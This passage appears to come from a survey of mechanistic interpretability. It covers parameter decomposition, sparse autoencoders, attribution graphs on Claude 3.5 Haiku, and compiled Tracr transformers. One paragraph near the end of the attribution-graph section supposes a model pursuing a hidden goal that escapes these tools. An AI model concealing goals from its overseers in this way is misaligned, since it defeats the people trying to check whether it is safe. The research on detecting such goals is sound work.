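Neurons 1, 3 and 5 are polysemantic, and a list of the inputs that activate them would look confusing. But the columns for x₁ and x₄ are identical, as are those for x₂ and x₅ and for x₃ and x₆, so the layer computes three ANDs, one for each pair. If x₁ and x₄ are on, neurons 1, 2 and 3 all output 1. If x₁ and x₃ are on, only neuron 1 outputs 1, and a threshold can remove this error.

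Adler and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on Boolean formulas such as "(x₁ AND x₄) OR (x₂ AND x₅)". They found matching signs far more often than chance would predict. They could extract the complete calculation for formulas without negated variables, and for a one-dimensional imitation of a vision task. They also found the codes in networks trained on formulas with negations. As the formulas grew, the networks ran out of room for separate codes and their accuracy broke down, which gives a mechanical reason why a network of a given size fails on larger problems.

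The method relies on similar columns for inputs that belong together. Newgas's circuit has no such columns, because it computes every pair and distributes its two weight values without a pattern. For deeper networks, Adler and colleagues propose splitting each table of weights into one part that decodes the previous layer's features and another that writes the next layer's codes. They have tried this only on networks with one hidden layer and an added layer that mixes the inputs.

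### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition doesn't assume that the network uses any particular code. According to *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), the method looks for a network's mechanisms in its weights because that is where training writes them. It expresses the weights as a sum of components and tries to make only a few of them necessary for any one input.

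In the pentagon network, the table W has one column per feature. The natural components are five tables, each containing one column of W and zeros elsewhere. If only feature 1 is active, the nonzero columns of the other four tables are multiplied by zero, so removing those tables does not change the output.

Braun and others introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, along with their compressed-computation network. It trains components to meet three conditions:

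- They add up to the original weights.
- For each input, the k most important components reproduce the network's output on their own. The method estimates importance from gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each component.
- Each component is simple, which the method encourages by penalising tables that cannot be written as a few products of one column and one row.

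This takes a lot of memory and compute, because each component is as large as the whole network. The user also has to choose k, the number of components an input needs, and nobody knows that number in advance for a real network.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, removed both problems. They split each table of weights into subcomponents, each of which is the product of one column and one row. It therefore reads a single direction and writes a single direction. A small network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays whole, and if g is 0, the method may remove any part of it. Training minimises

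L = L_sum + β₁L_random + β₂L_layer + β₃Σgᵖ.

L_sum measures how far the sum of the subcomponents is from the original weights. L_random is the change in the network's output after the random cuts, and L_layer is the same with cuts in only one layer at a time. The last term pushes the importances towards zero, so that g stays high only where a cut would substantially change the output. The β values set the relative weights of the terms, and p is a positive constant.

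Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested the method on small networks for which they had a clear expectation of the right answer:

| Network | Expected components | Attribution-based | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | One per feature | Found, but about 10% too small | Found, size within 1% |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | One per feature | Found, but about 10% too small | Found, size within 1% |
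| 5 features in 2 dimensions, with an extra layer that changes nothing | One per feature, two for the extra layer | Not found | Found |
| 100 functions in 50 neurons | One per function in the input weights | Found | Found |
| Same task, neurons spread over three layers | One per function in the input weights | Struggled | Found |

In the fourth network, the attribution-based method split the output weights into 100 parts, one per function, while the stochastic method treated them as a single block. Bushnaq and his co-authors think the split came from a bad choice of k.

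The last two tests are weaker than they look because they use Braun's task, and Bhagat and colleagues later showed that the network probably gains its advantage from the traces in the residual connection. The decomposition matched the weights closely, but the researchers based their expectations on a doubtful account of what those weights do. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their fourth-power network as a replacement test.

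### From toy networks to a language model

The largest decomposition so far is the work of researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and their collaborators. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split up a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest models have. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, minimises five terms:

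L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder.

The first term is new. Random cuts to supposedly unimportant subcomponents seldom include the most harmful combination, so the method also searches for the most harmful cuts and trains against them. For example, if two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions by the same amount, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output. The method should therefore count both as important.

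The frequency term, also new, penalises subcomponents that are needed for many inputs. Without it, a single subcomponent can perform several unrelated functions, much like a polysemantic neuron. The remainder term limits the size of whatever part of the weights the subcomponents leave out.

The method split 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 remained in use. On average, the model needs 205 of them at each position in a text. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts left in. Lower losses are better, and the last column gives the share of its original training the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

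| What remains | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant subcomponents cut by random amounts | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 12% |

The last column shows that the 205 subcomponents are missing much of what the model learned late in training, even though the losses look close together. In the adversarial test, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for harmful cuts and measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original's using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching but 25 after 160 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal. The researchers argue that a good decomposition need not withstand every such attack, but they don't claim to know how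 much it should withstand.

Nobody knows the correct decomposition of this model, so the evidence that the subcomponents are real is indirect. Many respond to recognisable kinds of text. For example, two of them together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". These two are in attention, the part of a language model that passes information between words. Subcomponents in attention usually span several of its parallel units, called heads, so an analyst who studied one head at a time would usually see only part of each. Bushnaq and colleagues also used what they learned from the decomposition to edit the model's weights by hand, which changed how it predicts emotions.

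According to an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the paper's method would have trouble separating circuits that are all in use at every position of every text. It identifies a component by the inputs that don't need it, and every input needs these circuits.

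## Sparse dictionaries: recovering features from a language model

Sharkey and colleagues describe reverse engineering an engine, a program or a network in three steps, which are splitting it into parts, describing what each part does and testing the descriptions. In a network, single neurons and attention heads are poor choices of parts because they are often polysemantic. The sparse autoencoder, which Bereska and colleagues used to count features, instead learns a dictionary of directions from the activations. Researchers hope these directions are the network's own features.

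### Training a dictionary

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time a medium-sized commercial model of the AI company Anthropic. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a large sample of text. At one layer, record the activation x for every token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. Compute a strength for each of the dictionary's features with an encoder, fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ).
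3. Rebuild the activation from these strengths with a decoder, x̂ = c + Σ fᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i.
4. Adjust the encoder, the directions and the constants to minimise the loss below, averaged over all the recorded activations.
5. Label each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

The loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is a penalty that adds up the strengths of the active features, each multiplied by the length of its direction, ‖dᵢ‖. The penalty pushes training toward using few features, and λ sets its weight. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, training could lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling the length of every direction.

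In the earlier example, the activation (5, 4) combined "plural", with direction (0.6, 0.8) and strength 5, and "French", with direction (1, 0) and strength 2. A dictionary of the two neurons' own directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), rebuilds this activation exactly with strengths 5 and 4, which add up to 9. A dictionary of "plural" and "French" also rebuilds it exactly, with strengths that add up to 7. The first term of the loss is the same for both dictionaries, but the penalty is smaller for the second.

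The penalty also makes strengths come out too small. If a single feature has a direction of length 1 and a true strength of 3, and λ is 1, the loss is (3 − f)² + f, which is lowest at f = 2.5. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with TopK, a design that has no penalty and instead keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

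Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the original ones. In the largest dictionary, 65 per cent of the features were "dead", meaning they were not active on any of 10 million tokens. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained a TopK dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, and only 7 per cent of those features were dead.

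To measure how much the dictionary missed, they ran GPT-4 with the rebuilt activations in place of the real ones. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing power. The same dictionary scores 98.2 per cent on a more common measure, which compares the damage from this substitution with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Setting them to zero does so much damage that even a poor dictionary scores well.

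### Why this could work, and what it assumes

The compressed-sensing guarantee described earlier is the mathematical case for penalizing total feature strength in the loss. When few features are active, the list of features with the smallest total strength that explains the activation is the correct one.

The guarantee doesn't carry over, for two reasons. The encoder computes all the strengths in one step, with one multiplication and a ReLU for each feature, which is faster than searching for them but less accurate. The guarantee also assumes the directions are known, but training has to find them at the same time as the strengths.

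The method also assumes that each feature has one fixed direction and that activations are sums of such directions, which may not be true for some features. In GPT-2, an early language model, the activations for the days of the week form a circle, which a dictionary can only approximate with several directions. The method also assumes that features are rarely active. Representing a property that almost every text has would add to the penalty on almost every token, so the penalty favors leaving the property out or breaking it up.

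### What a label is worth

One of the features in the 34-million-feature dictionary responds most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues had the language model Claude 3 Opus rate how well this label fitted about 1,000 texts that activated the feature. The label fitted all the texts with the strongest activations. The feature also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the dictionary had been trained only on text.

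Weaker activations included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, an online critique, objects that most of the feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge, so a label based on the strongest examples gives false confidence. Gao and colleagues describe a similar problem. One feature responded to "stop" only in phrases such as "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the label "the word stop" scored highly because the scoring method barely penalized labels that were too broad.

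Arithmetic allows a stricter check because researchers can list every case. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, adds two numbers below 100, and plotted each feature's response to all 10,000 pairs. They found they had mislabelled many features when they relied on example texts alone. One feature that seemed to mean "the sum ends in 5" really meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". They expect labels to be less accurate for vaguer subjects, such as different kinds of refusal.

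### From Dallas to Austin

A dictionary of activations lists the features present at one layer, but it doesn't show how the network computed them. A transcoder uses sparse features to predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input, so those features can replace the neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. Its loss, added up over all layers, is

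L = Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ tanh(c‖dᵢ‖aᵢ),

where y is the true output of a layer of neurons, ŷ the predicted output, aᵢ the strength of feature i and c a constant. The function tanh levels off at 1, so a very strong feature costs little more than a moderately strong one. The penalty therefore comes closer to counting the active features than to adding up their strengths.

| Model | Features | Active per token | Reconstruction error |
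|---|---|---|---|
| Small research model with 18 layers | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

When the transcoder replaced all its neurons, the small model still ranked the same next token first on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test left out prompts the model got wrong and easy prompts, which it completed correctly with more than 80 per cent confidence. Small errors in one layer pass into the next and grow.

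To study a single prompt, the researchers correct these errors by adding the difference between the true output and the predicted one at every layer and token. They call each difference an error node. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token draws from earlier tokens. The patched model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

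From this they draw an attribution graph, whose nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the error nodes and the possible outputs. Each arrow shows how much one node adds to another, which is the strength of the first multiplied by a weight. If a feature has strength 4 and the weight is 0.5, it adds 2 to the other feature's input. Such graphs can have millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20 per cent of the explanation. The researchers then group related features by hand.

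Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence, or it might have worked out the state first. The simplified graph contains both routes:

```
 capital ----> say a capital ---+
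                                +---> say Austin ---> "Austin"
 Dallas -----> Texas -----------+                        ^
   |                                                     |
   +-----------------------------------------------------+
```

The upper routes meet in a group of features that promote the word "Austin". The long arrow at the bottom is the shortcut, a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin". The drawing omits the direct connections from "Texas" and "say a capital" to the output.

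A graph of the patched model may not hold for the original model, so Lindsey and colleagues changed the features inside the original. When they suppressed "Dallas", the "Texas" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

They then suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and switched on "California" features taken from the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce this answer, so the model uses the intermediate step. Replacement features had to be activated more strongly when they didn't represent a US state, perhaps because such features fit the mechanism less well.

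### What the graph leaves unexplained

Error nodes influence the features that follow them, but they have no inputs in the graph and nobody can say what they mean. The researchers score a graph by the share of influence on its output that they can trace back to words in the prompt. In one example from the small model, that share was 61 per cent, and the other 39 per cent began at error nodes.

Unusual text makes this worse. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, for a program that searches for passwords. The model refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what in the request led to the refusal. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text and had few features for scrambled text.

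The graph also doesn't explain why the model draws information from one word and not another, since the researchers copy these choices from the original model. Sometimes these choices are the part that matters. When asked to pick the year the Second World War ended from three options, the model chose (B), 1945. According to the graph, it answered "B" because a feature marked option B as correct, but the graph doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

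A graph of active features also leaves out the inactive ones. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for familiar names switch off "can't answer the question" features, which are on by default. The suppressed features don't appear in the graph, so the researchers had to find them by comparing prompts about known and unknown people.

Each graph covers only one run, like an execution trace of a virtualized program. The transcoder may also reach the right output by a different mechanism from the model's. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with separate transcoders for each layer showed a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. The merged graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the mechanism if the model passes the information along step by step.

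Ameisen and colleagues measured this by making the same change in the patched and original models. One layer later, the directions of the two sets of effects had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. The differences then grew from layer to layer.

### Dictionaries that differ between runs

If a dictionary contained the network's own features, training it again should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and direction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its counterpart in the other dictionary. The paired dictionaries shared 42 per cent of their features for the small model Pythia 160M (32,000 features per dictionary)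 and 30 per cent for Llama 3 8B (131,000 features per dictionary). Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features appeared in no other run.

Many of the unshared features were easy to label. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its nearest counterpart in the second run responded to fragments of longer words. So a good label doesn't show that a second run would find the feature.

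Dictionaries trained with the penalty on total strength agreed more than TopK dictionaries did. Earlier work had found over 90 per cent agreement for small dictionaries of this older type on GPT-2. Agreement rose with training time and fell with dictionary size.

In June, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) gave the most detailed reply in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs, though their criterion for a match was looser than Paulo and Belrose's because they compared only the directions. Most features reappeared in either almost all of the other runs or almost none.

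The unstable features mattered little. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent for the stable ones, and their labels mentioned word fragments more often and phrases less often. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted four unstable features for every stable one to make up for the difference in frequency. Deleting the stable features still harmed the rebuilt activations and GPT-2's predictions far more.

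Individual unstable features did not reappear across runs, but together they filled nearly the same region of activation space in every run. If part of the activation space has no preferred directions, each run may produce a different set, and there would be no correct answer about which set the network uses.

Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from several runs, removed duplicates and built a dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new dictionary rebuilt activations almost as well as an ordinary one. Other recent methods tie each direction to examples from the data, or train on text the model has written.

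These remedies make dictionaries more consistent across runs, but the evidence comes from a small model and a small dictionary. Since agreement falls as dictionaries grow, one with 30 million features might need many more runs, each taking a lot of compute. A feature can also recur in every run because the training text contains the pattern, whether or not the network uses it.

### Features that split as the dictionary grows

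Larger dictionaries often divide a feature into narrower ones. In an early experiment, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, became three features in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. This might only mean that larger dictionaries capture finer detail, but *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that they also have a less welcome effect.

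First, they moved features from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones. Features unlike any in the smaller dictionary usually improved its reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had missed information. Then they trained a small dictionary on the directions of a larger one, to see whether the larger one's features had parts. A feature for Einstein split into features including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Large dictionaries therefore also combine several general features into one.

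The reason is that a combined feature can lower the penalty. The activation (5, 4) had a penalty of 7 with "plural" and "French" as separate features. A single "French plural" feature pointing straight at (5, 4) would reduce it to 6.4, the length of the activation. If the dictionary has enough room, training adds a feature for the combination, even if the network treats the two properties separately. Leask and colleagues give the example of three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary learns six features, one for each colour and shape, while a large one learns nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

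Splitting also affects attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The larger the transcoder, the fewer prompts each feature covered. Sometimes a narrow feature also takes over part of a general one, leaving, for example, a feature for US cities except New York and Los Angeles.

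The main technical response is the Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls. It is trained to reconstruct each activation from its first few features alone, then from a larger set, and so on, which encourages it to put general features first. Ameisen and colleagues think some hierarchy of this kind is necessary, but for now they group split features by hand. Leask and colleagues advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. That is reasonable if the autoencoder is used as a tool, but it gives up the idea of a single correct list of features.

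### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and trained dictionaries on the randomized models. A language model labeled each feature, then tried to predict from the label which words activated it. In many settings, especially for the larger models, the labels worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. Their accuracy fell to near chance only when each word got a new random vector every time it appeared.

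The text given to a random network is already sparse, because any one word is rare. If the network passes this structure on, a dictionary can find a feature for each word, and such features are easy to label. Good labels therefore don't prove that the network has learned anything.

Heap and colleagues also found that features in later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract features. In the random networks, features responded to only one or a few words at every depth. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, compared dictionaries for trained and random versions of Pythia-1B. The trained model's dictionaries did much better on most tests but only slightly better on automatic labelling, and the random network's did better on one test of whether removing features affects only the intended property. The objection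 therefore counts heavily against labelling scores and less against the dictionaries themselves.

### Weak results against simple probes

A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a chosen property, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. If dictionary features match concepts that the network uses, they should be good inputs for probes, particularly when examples are scarce. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 datasets, using activations from Gemma 2 9B.

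One study simulated a practitioner who tries five standard methods on each dataset and keeps the one that does best on held-out examples. When probes built from up to 128 dictionary features were added to the options, the practitioner picked them for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The new probes also didn't help when examples were few or unbalanced, or when labels were wrong.

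They often did worse than an ordinary probe when the test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language. One probe for the phrase "living room" shows why. Its most relevant feature responded to mentions of living rooms, but another responded to materials for scientific experiments, which had presumably been common in the training examples by chance. Removing the less relevant features improved the probe.

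Gao and colleagues had earlier reported that single dictionary features beat single activation entries on 61 such tasks. That is much easier than beating an ordinary probe, which combines all the entries.

Defenders of dictionaries reply that a probe can only find what someone thought to look for. Lindsey and colleagues say that forming the right hypothesis is often the hardest step, and that their graphs revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, though they call this a subjective judgement. For example, they found that the model picks a rhyme before it writes the line that ends with it. Kantamneni and colleagues accept that dictionaries may help with other tasks, but when they tested whether dictionaries could reveal mislabelled data and misleading patterns in a dataset, simpler methods found the same problems.

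### Tests where the true features are known

When a model's true features are unknown, researchers can test dictionaries on synthetic activations built from features they chose. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained four kinds of dictionary, each with the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

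When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, each of the four kinds of dictionary accounted for 71 per cent of the variation, but TopK found only 43 per cent of the true features and the other three, including Matryoshka, found 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the features they found were among the most common. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9 per cent of them, while another type, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200.

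The test is hard because the layer had only 100 dimensions. By the rule from compressed sensing, recovering 20 active features out of 3,200 takes about 20 × ln(160), or roughly 100 dimensions, before constant factors. But TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, which shows that the directions could be learned, so the difficulty of the task doesn't explain the other methods' poor results. The result also means that a dictionary can rebuild activations fairly well with the wrong features.

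Using real activations from Gemma 2 2B, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with three restricted versions. One kept the directions fixed at random values, another kept the encoder fixed at random values, and the third let the directions move only slightly from a random start.

| Test | Trained dictionary | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Variation accounted for | 0.85 | 0.79 |
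| Automatic labelling | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding named properties with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing the model's behaviour through features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The baseline that lets directions move is only partly random, because each direction can move until its cosine with its starting point falls to 0.8. At that limit, it can overlap by 0.6 with any given feature perpendicular to the starting point, whereas two random directions in a layer with 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02. The versions with fixed parts also stayed competitive, so this movement explains only part of the result. A new dictionary method now has to beat such baselines for its scores to be informative.

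Shi and colleagues grade evidence on a scale that runs from showing that a property is present in the activations to explaining how the network computes with it. Labelling scores and probes belong near the bottom. The swap from Texas to California ranks much higher, because it changed the model's answer as predicted from the graph. The strongest evidence that some recovered features are the network's own therefore comes from individual cases, while tests on whole dictionaries are mostly discouraging.

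### How much of a current model can be read

Researchers can read only a small part of a large language model this way. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Each graph explains the choice of a single token, and a trained reader needs one to two hours to get the overall picture. The follow-up experiments take more time.

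These figures date from March 2025 and describe Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. Today's strongest models are far more capable and produce much longer outputs. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so the same tools would probably explain less of today's strongest models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes software that outsiders can use to apply the method to models with public weights. The weight-based methods avoid some problems of dictionaries but have been applied only to much smaller models.

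The gaps matter most when someone wants to rule something out. If a graph shows a model working towards a hidden goal, an experiment can confirm it, but a goal missing from every graph may still lie in the error nodes or the suppressed features, or appear only with a prompt that nobody tried. Lindsey and colleagues write that their present methods' failure to find problems should do very little to reassure anyone that a model is safe.

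## Networks compressed or scrambled on purpose

Nobody knows what a language model's own features are, so researchers cannot check a dictionary's features against them. Some researchers avoid this problem by compressing or scrambling a program or network they already know. They can then compare the result with the original, much as a software protector can compare P′ with P.

### Compiling a program into a transformer

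*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer alternates attention layers, which pass information between positions in a text, with layers of neurons, which work on each position separately. At each position, all layers read from and add to a shared vector called the residual stream.

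The programs are in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to operations a transformer can perform. This one computes, at every position, what fraction of the letters so far are x:

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the text "xacx", the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line pairs every position with itself and the positions before it, and the third averages is_x over those positions, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. Tracr turns the first line into neurons and the other two into an attention head. Like an ordinary compiler, it first translates the program into an intermediate form, called Craft, which serves as its assembly language.

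Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, perpendicular to those of the other variables, so a compiled network has no superposition. This program takes 14 dimensions. Two hold is_x and frac_prevs, and the other 12 hold the input, such as the letter at each position and the position's number.

### Squeezing 14 dimensions into six

Lindner and colleagues then forced the variables to share dimensions. They put a table of weights W between the layers and the residual stream. The layers write to a narrower stream through W and read from it through W with its rows and columns swapped, as in the pentagon network. They trained only W, to keep the final output and the output of every layer close to those of the original network.

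With six dimensions, the network did the task about as well as with 14. Below six, it got worse. Since the researchers knew all 14 variables, they could look up what had happened to each of them in a version with eight dimensions:

- The letter x, is_x and frac_prevs mostly kept separate dimensions, because the answer depends on them.
- The letters a, b and c disappeared. The program only needs to know whether a letter is x.
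- The position numbers shared dimensions. Each position has only one number, so two of them are never active together.
- The directions for is_x and the letter x overlapped somewhat, probably because they carry nearly the same information.

Principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions in which activations vary most, served as a comparison and did not select the variables that the task needs. The results of the trained compression largely match those of the toy networks, in which training also dropped unimportant features and let features that rarely occur together share dimensions.

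A second program sorts a list of distinct numbers. For each number, it counts how many numbers in the list are no larger than it, and an attention head then moves the number to that position. For (30, 10, 20), the counts are 3, 1 and 2. The compressed version sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

Lindner and colleagues traced the gap to the variable that holds the target place. The compiled network has a separate dimension for every possible place, so it represents the third place as a 1 in the third dimension. The compressed network seems to store the place as a number in a single dimension. It follows the same steps, but an analyst looking for the compiled program's variable would not find it. Software protectors do something similar on purpose when they change how a program stores a value.

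The researchers call this a setback because the program no longer exactly matches what the compressed network does. The result also weakens the idea that a superposed network has one true original behind it. Here an original existed, and training penalised the compressed network at every layer for departing from it, but the network still learned a different encoding.

### From weights back to code

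A compiler that turns known programs into networks can also produce training data for a decompiler. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them with Tracr and trained a transformer to translate the weights back into code. On 1,000 new programs, 26 per cent of its answers were identical to the original, 91 per cent ran, and 73 per cent computed the same thing. One answer, for example, replaced the absolute value of a number with "the number if it is positive, otherwise 0", which gives the same result because the number was a count and could not be negative.

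The 73 per cent result is less impressive than it sounds. In a sample of 10,000 of the random programs, about 60 per cent behaved exactly like at least one other, so some behaviours are common and easier to match. The decompiler also has about a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it decompiles, and it was trained only on Tracr's weights, most of which are zero. Thurnherr and Riesen suggested training it next on compressed Tracr networks, which would have directly tested whether decompilation works on networks with superposition.

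Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) thought even the compressed networks were too artificial, because parts that were zero before compression stay zero. For *InterpBench*, they trained new, more ordinary-looking transformers to follow the same programs by swapping values between runs. If the values of is_x from a run on "cxx" replace those in a run on "xac", the program outputs 0, 1/2 and 2/3 instead of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Training pushes the network to do the same when the researchers swap the activations of the matching layer. It also penalizes the network if swapping any other part changes the output, since otherwise parts outside the program could contribute to the output.

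The collection has 86 networks, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. It has helped researchers rank methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task. But they can't use it to test how well dictionaries undo superposition, because each network performs a single task and has too few features to need superposition. Researchers still use compiled programs for known answers, for example in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026).

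In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) took small transformers that had been trained in the ordinary way, not built by the compiler, and rewrote each as a program in a version of RASP. The rewriting is exact once a linear formula replaces a scaling step called layer normalisation, but the program can be enormous. A four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a text became a program of 16,201,616 lines. After the researchers removed every part whose absence hardly changed the output, three lines remained. A one-layer network trained on the same task started at 56 lines and shrank to the same three.

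An analyst who lifts a virtualized program and lets a compiler optimise it goes through the same two stages. The method also works without finding feature directions in the residual stream, because it multiplies the weight tables together until their rows and columns stand for letters and positions. It therefore doesn't matter how the letters shared dimensions in between.

The method worked only on some networks. The researchers trained on texts of up to about 50 symbols and tested on texts of up to 150. They could recover a short program for all eight algorithmic tasks where a network also handled the longer texts, but for none of the three where no network did. On a second set of tasks, involving simple formal languages, they succeeded with 9 of the 14 networks that handled longer texts and with none of the other three. They counted a program as a success if it matched the network on at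 least 90 per cent of inputs, which is a looser standard than an obfuscator has to meet. Networks with different random starting weights could yield different programs, though these were often similar. The researchers think it unlikely that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program.

### A language model with a shuffled vocabulary

Companies that send confidential text to a language model on someone else's server would like the server to process it without being able to read it. Encryption methods that allow this are slow, so some researchers scramble the model's inputs or activations instead. *PermLLM* (2024), for example, shuffles activations with secret permutations during the steps that are slow to run under encryption, and argues that the chance of guessing the right permutation is negligible.

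*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* examined whether such scrambling also hides how a model works. The study reduced PermLLM's scheme to its simplest form. A language model's vocabulary gives each token a number, and the researchers shuffled these numbers once, at random, and kept the new order. "Mary" might move from 5,000 to 31,207. Using the new numbering, they trained a 124-million-parameter network with GPT-2-small's architecture from scratch on educational web text, then compared it with OpenAI's standard GPT-2-small.

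The task was to complete sentences that name two people and then have one of them hand something over. For example, "When John and Mary went shopping, John gave a bag to" should be followed by "Mary". The researchers measured how strongly the network favoured "Mary" over "John". They then used activation patching, which meant running the network on an altered sentence that leads to the wrong answer, copying in one activation from the run on the original sentence, and checking whether the right answer came back. If it did, that activation carried information the task needs.

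In the standard model, the important information was at the second mention of the first name until about layer 6, moved to the end of the sentence by layer 8, and hardly changed after that. In the shuffled model, it followed the same route less sharply, and layers 9 to 11 kept changing the result. The study concludes that shuffling preserves the overall circuit but makes its details harder to trace.

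The comparison does not support the second half of that conclusion. A model uses a token's number only to look up the token's starting vector, which is a row in its embedding table. Suppose "John" has the row (1, 0) and "Mary" has the row (0, 1). If someone swaps both their numbers and their rows, "Mary" still gets (0, 1), and every later activation stays the same. A network trained from scratch begins with random rows, so the numbering makes no systematic difference to what it learns. GPT-2 uses the same table to score the next token, so the new order applies there too. A fixed shuffle should therefore produce the same kind of network with the rows in a different order.

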